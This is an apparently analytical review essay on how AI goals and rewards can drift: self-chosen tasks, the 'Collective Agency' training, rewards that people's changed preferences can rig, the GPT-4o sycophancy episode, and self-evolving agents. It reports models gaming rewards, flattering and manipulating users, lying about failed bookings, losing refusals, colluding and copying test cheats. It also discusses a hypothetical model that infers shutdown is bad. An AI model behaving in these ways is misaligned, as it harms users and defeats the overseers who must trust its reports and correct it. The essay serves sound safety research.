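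Inventing goals is a separate skill, and early attempts were unimpressive. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), a four-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote its own tasks, carried them out and kept notes. It produced a calculator, a password generator and several programs that check for perfect and square numbers, all common exercises in training data. It sometimes repeated a task because it had not recorded that the task was finished. When a user asked for more novelty, it complied on the next run but didn't save the request, so later runs had no record of it.

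### What models do when the choice is theirs

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions, guessed its ingredients in order, and learned whether the guess was right. Each potion needed two or four ingredients. Players then took a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones that they could work out from the rest. They got no bonus for learning the recipes.

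People tended to explore and then rehearse what they had found. They were right 40% of the time while choosing freely and 64% on the familiar potions in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during free choice and then dropped sharply in the test, because they had kept brewing potions they already knew. Most models also repeated goals more often than people, and several favoured easier potions or whichever came first on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, scoring almost perfectly on the familiar potions, although its choices were still less varied than people's.

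Molinaro and colleagues describe the repeated brewing as reward hacking. That is a little harsh, since nothing in the game defined success as learning every recipe. But the pattern is relevant to dynamic rewards, because a model that chooses its own training tasks and gets credit for succeeding can raise its score by choosing tasks it has already mastered. MAGELLAN avoids this by giving mastered goals a learning progress of zero.

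A longer experiment found much more exploration. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 in control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen copies spent 30 hours there, each starting with the instruction "Begin". The island and the agent's immediate context reset every hour, but the agent kept files of memories and techniques.

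The agents built towers, climbed hills and invented versions of bowling and basketball. One drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier drawings each time to choose a new one. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown mid-jump, which the designers did not know their simulator allowed. When the researchers later set specific goals, experienced agents generally did better than new ones. For example, they got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point in an hour, compared with 3.5 for new agents.

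The agents' curiosity came partly from a file in the main experiment that described them as naturally curious and easily bored. Their longer projects depended heavily on their notes, since the model's parameters never changed. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of the mid-jump throw from one agent's files, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the highest point. Notes could also preserve mistakes. One agent had recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers removed that belief from its notes.

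This is a fairly reassuring form of self-direction, because people can read the notes and delete them. It would be less reassuring if developers trained the model on its chosen activities, since the habits would then be in its parameters. Cloos and colleagues warn that self-directed play can conflict with following instructions and could weaken oversight. They recommend limiting it to isolated environments where everything is recorded.

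Models seemed to make very different choices in the potion game and on the island, but the two set-ups also differed in the models used, their instructions, their memory and the time available. If a model had strong goals of its own, its choices should depend less on the set-up than these results suggest they do.

### Training a model towards an open-ended value

Neither of those experiments used the model's choices to train it. In *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency* (2025), Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues at the company Integral AI combined self-rewarding training with a deliberately open-ended aim. They call this aim Collective Agency and define it as the "infinite expansion of agency across spacetime". Its four parts are knowledge, benevolence, power (the capacity to carry out intentions) and vitality (the ability to renew, grow and endure).

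The researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 1,000 prompts about everyday decisions, such as planning a family trip. For each training prompt, gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model with public parameters, wrote eight answers under instructions to maximise Collective Agency. The same model then scored each answer from 0 to 5, and each update favoured the answers that scored above the group's average. The researchers left the instructions out of the updates so that the model would learn to answer the same way without them. They repeated this until the scores levelled off.

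The scoring rubric gives 0 to an answer that does harm, spreads misinformation or coerces, and 1 to an answer with no real effect on Collective Agency (CA). A correct, modest answer to a modest question could therefore score just one point more than a harmful one. A score of 5 requires a "transformative" advance in all four parts of CA with no downsides. To avoid confusing users, the instructions for writing answers also include the line "Try not to mention about CA or its aspects explicitly", so the model in effect practises pursuing an aim that it does not disclose.

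The researchers used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the trained model's or the original model's answers to 100 new prompts better reflected Collective Agency. They counted only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The trained model won 87.2% of these comparisons and the original won 12.8%. General abilities hardly changed. Accuracy went from 73.0% to 72.4% on following instructions and from 37.0% to 36.6% on advanced science questions, and stayed at 34.4% on competition mathematics.

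The paper includes no safety tests. Its general benchmarks do not measure whether the model deceives users, helps with harmful requests or resists correction, and the paper leaves effects on harmlessness and honesty to future work. It also acknowledges that a model that scores itself could reinforce a drift in its values.

The 87.2% figure shows that the model learned to write answers that fit a definition, according to a judge applying the same definition. Nothing prompted the untrained model to fit that definition, so it was easy to beat. Comparing the trained model with the untrained model under the special instructions would have shown how much the training added to a simple prompt. In the published example about digitising an archive, the judge praised the winning answer for community engagement and clear documentation. Those are good qualities in a plan, but they don't show that the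 model pursues knowledge or power when it acts.

To test whether a model has learned to value power and its own survival, researchers could offer it more access than a task requires, or tell it that it will soon be replaced, and compare its behaviour with the original model's. A model with those values might take the access or object to the replacement, while one that had only learned a style of planning would act much as before.

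### The case for open-ended goals

Anantaprayoon and colleagues argue that fixed values such as helpfulness and honesty may not be enough for very capable systems. Models can already learn to persuade raters of false answers, and a single fixed objective could let one outlook displace others. They expect Collective Agency to be harder to game because an answer has to advance all four of its parts together. This is hard to test inside their training loop because the model being trained also judges the answers. An abstract standard also leaves more room for lenient judging than a mathematics answer does.

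The island experiment is a better argument, because agents without an assigned task learned something their designers did not know. But *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* argues that systems which keep generating new behaviour are hard to predict, control and keep aligned, so safety work should come before their release. That view is compatible with letting agents explore in a closed simulation, as Cloos and colleagues did.

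What happens depends largely on whether the model chooses only its tasks or also the standard for success. MAGELLAN lets the agent decide what to practise, but a fixed rule determines whether it succeeded, so people can tell when it has failed. Dynamic Alignment lets the model decide what counts as success, so its score could rise because its behaviour improved or because its idea of benevolence changed. The benefits of exploration are a good reason to let models choose tasks, but a much weaker reason to let them set the standard.

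### Could a model reason its way to a different goal?

So far, models' goals have changed through training. A capable model might also revise its goals by thinking about them, without a faulty reward or a further update to its weights. Developers describe what they want in general terms such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm", which leave many cases open and sometimes conflict. A model that works on long projects will meet such cases and have to decide what its instructions are meant to achieve. It may reach a conclusion its developers would reject, and if it can keep notes, it may continue to act on that conclusion.

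A model that adopts Collective Agency as its goal would value the ability to endure and accept that agency should expand without limit. From those two premises, it could infer in a few steps that being switched off is bad. Nothing in the published results suggests that gpt-oss-20b made this inference, but the definition of Collective Agency does not rule it out.

Reasoning could also lead a model towards better behaviour. One agent on the island claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, then checked its logs and found the catches had happened too quickly to be genuine. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Similarly, a model might notice that it had been flattering users and decide that being helpful does not mean flattering them. Whether reflection helps depends on what the model treats as fixed. A model that gives weight to human correction has a reason to ask before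 acting on a surprising conclusion.

There is little evidence on how models regard changes to their own values. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which their preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to be more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. The researchers stress that this does not show models actively resisting change. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not work harder for outcomes they rated highly, which is another reason for caution. A more useful experiment would give a model the same practical choices before and after it reasoned at length about its aims and saved its conclusions. Any change in its choices would come from the reasoning or the saved notes, because the model's parameters would be the same.

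## What if the reward comes from people whose preferences the model can change?

People's goals can change too, and a chatbot can help change them. If users' reactions supply the reward, the chatbot could earn better ratings either by giving better answers or by making its users easier to please.

### A person who changes along the way

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. At each step, a system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation, and the rule for the reward never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the rule change as well. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

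M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible situations and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of mental states the person can be in, which covers anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to action a when it turns situation s into s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with the person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and leaves the person in state θ′.

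The model's action affects the person's next preferences, θ′, which are then used to judge its next action. The person's preferences at different times may disagree, so developers have to decide which ones to use when scoring each step.

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him believe them, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original views.

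| Bob's state | Score for leaving him alone | Score for showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the reward for each step is Bob's judgment of it at the time. Over H steps, leaving him alone gives a total reward of 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time gives −100 on the first step and 100 on each later one, for a total of 100(H − 2). Over two steps, showing him the theories totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. With any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest reward is to convert Bob immediately, although he strongly objects at the time. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the reward is riggable.

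Bob's greater satisfaction shows that the system has done him a favour only if the two versions of Bob score on the same scale. Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows why this is doubtful. A person in one state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and in the other state scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions would rather the system did nothing. But over ten steps, doing nothing gives a total score of 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping gives 185, because the second version scores everything higher.

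### Locking preferences in

One possible fix is to count only the preferences Bob had at the start. If developers record his preferences while he holds his original views, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a believer by then, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Recording his preferences again periodically might not help, because Bob would still be a believer and would ask for more.

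Optimizing for initial preferences doesn't always remove the incentive to change people, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. A system that optimizes for his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates every step −10.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

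Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including the two above.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back on everything | Ignores all earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks preferences in, and can still push Derek into poetry |
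| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Cannot aim for anything better than that, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Allows influence that pays off immediately, and makes the system less capable |
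| Privileged reward | One version that developers consider correct | Developers may choose wrongly, and serving that version can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Under the final-reward rule, even one step makes converting Bob worthwhile, because the converted Bob scores the conversion at +100. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it, by which point it may have flattered or misled them. They acknowledge that such comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions.

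ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, requires that every version of the person consider a policy at least as good as inaction (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). It then rules out any policy for which another passing policy is better for one version of the person and no worse for the others. This works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob, the rule allows only inaction.

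A better formula may not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge Diana to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has more energy, she wants to be nudged even at times when she is tired. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, so any rule based only on them must treat Diana and Bob alike. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, and their reason must be something the numbers leave out, such as whether the new preference rests on false beliefs.

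Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging how a system changes a person's preferences, and not just whether it satisfies them. For example, they want people to endorse the changes on reflection, and they want limits on manipulation. They also cite decades of evidence that people often form preferences while choosing. If so, a system may have no preexisting preferences to satisfy. Their criteria might distinguish Diana from Bob, but Bob, once converted, could sincerely endorse his new beliefs, so developers would still need some independent view of what is true.

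### How far ahead the system plans

Bob's case seems to favour short horizons, since a system that planned only two steps ahead would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible states, assuming that the change is permanent and actions have predictable results. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person, every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough. The theorem depends only on how high the rewards can go, so it applies to good changes as well as bad ones. A longer horizon also allows kinds of influence that take many steps.

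But a short horizon can leave out the later harms of influence. A recommender that plans one step ahead will show clickbait because users click on it, without accounting for the trust they later lose in its recommendations. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn how to make people addicted, which takes longer than misleading them once.

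It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, each time picking the one it predicted would lead to the most viewing over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on its latest results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will converge on the best long-term strategy. Imperfect predictions and shifts in users' behaviour may weaken this effect in practice. A chatbot trained on whether users return the following week could acquire a long horizon in the same way, even if training scored each answer separately. Developers would then lose some of the protection that ordinary training provides against deliberate rigging.

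### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what language models learn from users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the simulated users gave some answers a thumbs up and others a thumbs down, and the researchers trained the model on these ratings. They ran this in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

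- **Therapy:** users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings:** a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
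- **Politics:** the model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

In the therapy and politics settings, the model told users what they already wanted to hear. Only the other two settings involved changing what users wanted or did, which is closer to Bob's case. The researchers call one of those two, the advice setting, unrealistic. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models exploit people's existing weaknesses than that they reshape preferences.

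The most worrying result came from the therapy setting when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say the users were gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

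Two attempts at prevention had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. When the researchers asked a model trained on the therapy setting to reason before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

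The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Training over as many as ten steps did not make the behaviour noticeably worse than training over one or two, but training over more steps was too unstable to test the theory about horizons properly.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the results don't measure how often real users would. They do show that a model can learn to identify such users even when they are rare. Paid raters should be harder to exploit because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate its answer. But Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

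### Training on real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment by Meta with real users of its chatbot. Users can attach a heart emoji to a message, and they do so about once in every thousand messages. Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. It then compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each on at least a million real prompts.

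| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. When hearts had the highest weight in the reward, it sometimes said goodbye in every message, whatever the user wrote. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The model became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship.

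This is ordinary reward hacking, and fairly harmless compared with the simulated therapy. The researchers did not measure whether users' preferences changed. The gain was also small in absolute terms, at roughly 280 extra hearts per million messages. They suggest that future work train on signals such as trust or retention (whether users keep coming back). That would reward longer-lasting influence on users, whether good or bad.

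### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had a similar problem. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April. The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

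OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

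Automated tests of the model's behaviour before release generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users seemed to like the model, but this was weak evidence because the trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped to train it, and would have shared their bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

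OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials went well. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

The correction took only a few days. User feedback helped reveal the problem because enough people could still recognise flattery and object to it. If the model had already changed their preferences, as in the example of Bob, they would probably have given the update a thumbs up.

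### Would long-term satisfaction be a better reward?

OpenAI said in its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this lengthens the horizon. It should help with flattery that, like clickbait, users enjoy at first and later distrust. It would not protect someone like Bob, whose conversion brings the model reward because he stays satisfied afterwards.

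Some real users resemble Bob. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in only fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got a thumbs up more often than average.

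Users' later reactions depended on the kind of harm. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them, and many quickly regretted it. In another group of about 50, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other false stories that Claude had endorsed. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most went on believing. Ratings were below average when users had sent Claude's messages, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. A reward based on long-term satisfaction could therefore penalise the first kind of harm and reward the second.

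These conversations cannot show how much Claude changed anyone's mind, since some users may have arrived with their beliefs already formed. Experiments can measure a model's effect by comparing people who talk to it with people who don't. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative techniques, and separately whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. A developer who trains on user feedback could run the same measurements before and after each update, and would then have evidence of the model's influence that doesn't depend on user approval.

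## Does behaviour drift when a model keeps learning after release?

OpenAI could undo its April 2025 update within days because it knew when the model had changed and still had the old version. Some agents change on their own as they work, so no release date marks the change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) sorts these changes by the part of the agent they affect.

| Part that changes | How it changes | What drives the change |
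|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's parameters) | The model trains on tasks it sets itself | Usually a reward, such as whether a solution runs correctly |
| Memory | The agent saves notes on past tasks, and later prompts include them | A record of what succeeded, sometimes with users' ratings |
| Tools | The agent writes or downloads programs and reuses them | A record of what worked |
| Working procedure | A search program tries different sequences of steps | A reward (the score on test tasks) that selects a procedure but does not train the model |

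Only new weights change the model itself. As with the island agents' notes, people can undo the other changes by deleting what was added.

A model that drifts can lose a restraint or gain a new goal. If it loses a restraint, such as refusing to write malware, it does harmful things when a user asks. If it gains a new goal, it works towards an outcome that nobody requested, across varied situations. A fall in refusals is evidence of a lost restraint but little evidence of a new goal.

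### Training on self-set tasks

Shao and colleagues tested four models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model writes coding problems and solves them while a program checks the answers. On 400 harmful requests, each model's share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points after training. Two of the models specialised in code, and their refusal rates for malware requests fell from about 32% to 0.6% in one and 5% in the other. When the researchers ran the training themselves and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

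The decline seems more likely to come from intensive training on a narrow skill than from the reward. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model to imitate correct solutions from one run, without any reward, its safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% under the reward. The problems and solutions contained nothing harmful. Other researchers have found that intensive training on a narrow skill can weaken refusals in ordinary fine-tuning too. The reward depended on an external program that checked whether the code was correct, and it did not encourage the models to keep refusing.

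A second system, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by practising increasingly difficult tasks. Its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Before training, it refused harmful instructions, but afterwards it began work on a video designed to frighten unsuspecting viewers. Some of the rise may reflect greater skill, since its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor also tripled. The models in both experiments lost restraints, but neither experiment tested whether they pursued anything they had not been asked to do.

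### Tools and procedures

A system can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even if its underlying model doesn't change. Shao and colleagues used a search program to test 20 rounds of changes to a procedure for coding tasks. The best-scoring procedure made three separate attempts at each task and then chose among them. The system's refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

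Simple arithmetic could explain most of this fall. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the procedure always preferred an answer to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did:

0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 ≈ 4.8%

Attempts by the same model are not really independent, so the close match is partly luck.

The tool experiments are harder to interpret. Agents wrote a tool for a harmless job and then faced a similar job with a security risk. Across eight models, they handled the second job unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In a separate example, an agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The researchers did not compare these agents with ones that wrote new code each time, so reuse may not have caused the failures.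 The results show carelessness about security rather than a lost restraint or a new goal.

### Memories of harmless work

The largest fall in refusals occurred in an agent that kept a memory of its past work. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4% of malware requests before this and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt. Its rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The new prompt also encouraged the agent to use what had worked before, so the saved strategies may not account for the whole change.

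In a better-controlled test, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026) gave seven models memories of harmless web and household tasks, and every model then carried out more harmful requests. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser tasks without the memories and 51% with them. It carried out 38% when given extra instructions of the same length instead, so the content of the memories mattered.

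Zhao and colleagues also read the cases where a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories described how to carry out a task, and none showed when to stop. In the household tests, however, 18% to 39% of these changes occurred because a memory helped the agent format its commands correctly, a skill it had previously lacked. When the memories included refusals, agents behaved more safely but also turned down harmless requests. This suggests that memory shifts a general balance between acting and refusing, which fits weakened restraint better than a new goal.

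### When the record includes ratings

A record of past work becomes more like a reward when it includes scores. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of actions and ratings, and then a new request. In one case, the history showed that refunds had satisfied customers 99.5% of the time, while explaining the company's policy had satisfied them 2% of the time. A customer then asked what the exchange policy was, and the agent refunded their latest order.

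Across seven leading models, agents repeated what had succeeded before, even against the interests of users or the company, in more than 60% of cases. The rate varied widely between models. In one run, GPT-5 did this in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. When someone with a gunshot wound asked whether to go to hospital, Gemini offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, because that had earned good ratings before, while Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call an ambulance. None of the models acted unsafely when they had no memory.

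The researchers wrote these histories so that the harmful action had the best record, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often real agents would behave this way. They also ran a less scripted test, in which a service agent built up its own memory over 100 conversations with simulated customers. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then deteriorated sharply after an unjustified refund earned a high rating. But simulated customers can be unrealistic too. According to the published instructions, one was to give a high score only if a salesperson lied about a drone.

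*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) uses the term "in-context reward hacking" for cases where feedback after release raises both the measured objective and its harmful side effects, without any training. In one experiment, GPT-4 repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, even when the prompt told the model to avoid toxicity.

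The prompts had already given these agents the goal of pleasing customers or attracting attention, so the results do not show that it became the models' own. The feedback trained them to reach it in a harmful way.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the effect of ratings from that of the stored memories. The researchers planted misleading advice among accurate memories and tested models over three rounds, with and without a simulated user whose ratings rewarded risky shortcuts. On questions about subjects such as health and finance, Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers 82% of the time in the first round and 81% in the third without ratings. With ratings, the figure rose from 83% to 90%. On tasks with tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe behaviour rose even without ratings, from 75.9% to 84.3%, and rose more with them, from 73.5% to 94.0%. The planted advice caused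 most of the unsafe behaviour before any ratings were given, so the study mainly shows models relying on bad information, which ratings can make worse.

### Rewards for breaking a trained habit

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether experience could override a habit that developers had trained into agents, which was to use a coding tool for mathematics. Agents lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore improved the expected score only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one. Skipping the tool was usually sensible on easy problems, and the researchers looked at whether agents then skipped it on hard ones.

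The experiment used two versions of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained to use the tool with DPO and the other with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Each version then worked on easy problems, with its past choices and rewards in its prompt. The table shows the results on hard problems.

| Model | Tool use, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, without the extra training | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
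| Qwen with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

The trained models lost their habit of using the tool, but they did not become better at pursuing reward. Under the stated payoffs, the GRPO model's average score on hard problems fell from about 2.5 points to 2.0, because it lost more points on wrong answers than it saved by using the tool less. An agent seeking reward effectively would have kept using the tool. These models seem to have copied a pattern from their recent history. Their tool use fell over several rounds, with no single tipping point.

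Han and colleagues then studied imitation. Eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder gained 20% of its capital if enough agents colluded and lost 20% otherwise. Agents that stayed out neither gained nor lost capital, so colluding was profitable on average if it was more than 50% likely to succeed. When success needed four colluders, 76.8% of agents without special training colluded, compared with 57.1% after DPO training against collusion and 35.7% after GRPO.

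All the agents saw what the others had done and earned. When collusion needed only two or four agents to succeed, it rose over three rounds, even among the trained agents. In one game, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early failures reduced it, often to almost nothing. The agents lost a trained restraint when colluding was rewarded, and that reward was part of their assigned game.

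The effects of training lasted better in another test, where agents had to negotiate a number up or down according to an assigned role. The DPO-trained model rarely broke its role in any of the six rounds, while the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini broke theirs increasingly often.

### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied imitation on a much larger scale, with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but they were forbidden to write code just to pass the faulty test. Most of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, whose weights never changed.

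Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

From the second round, agents could read their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because problems that were easy to cheat on would produce both more cheats to see and more copying. In another experiment, Vaid planted the record that agents saw. Adding one accepted cheat to it raised cheating from 44% to 96% for the same model, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

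Cheats spread even though an AI reviewer rejected almost all of them. Of the agents that then saw one, 34% also cheated. They could learn from the record both a working method and what the system would accept.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and showed every agent the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

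The behaviour did not last long outside the setting that produced it. In the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The agents seem to have become less restrained when others appeared to have permission, rather than to have formed a lasting goal of passing tests by any means. Models also differed in how consistently they followed the rule, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

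The effect could last longer if developers trained a model on work that the system had accepted, which Vaid did not test. Copied cheats would then shape the model's weights, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' results suggest that other misconduct could follow.

### When the evaluator changes

An agent can also adapt to a judge without changing its weights. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, built an agent that chose among 11 strategies, which were short instructions such as to reason step by step. A judge compared each answer with a baseline, and the agent became more likely to reuse strategies that won. Liu then measured how far habits from one kind of task altered the agent's choices on another:

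carry-over = (distance between the strategy mixes learned with and without the earlier task) / (size of the mix learned without it)

Average carry-over from the earlier task ranged from 0 to 1.18 across eight set-ups, where 0 means the earlier task had no lasting effect. It was 1.06 with Qwen3.7-plus as the judge and 0.03 when a DeepSeek model judged its own answers.

With GPT-4o as the judge, carry-over was 1.18 in May 2026 and exactly zero in each of eight runs in June. Liu attributes the drop to an unannounced update to GPT-4o. A fault in those runs seems at least as likely, since chance wins and losses should have shifted the mix slightly even under an impartial judge. Carry-over also rose again on 27 June, to about 1.25.

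The agents in this audit learned which style a judge preferred, and their strategies hardly changed the content of their answers. They did not lose any restraints or gain any goals. The practical risk is that a developer who uses another company's model as a judge may not know when the reward has changed.

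## Which safeguards have been proposed, and how well do they work?

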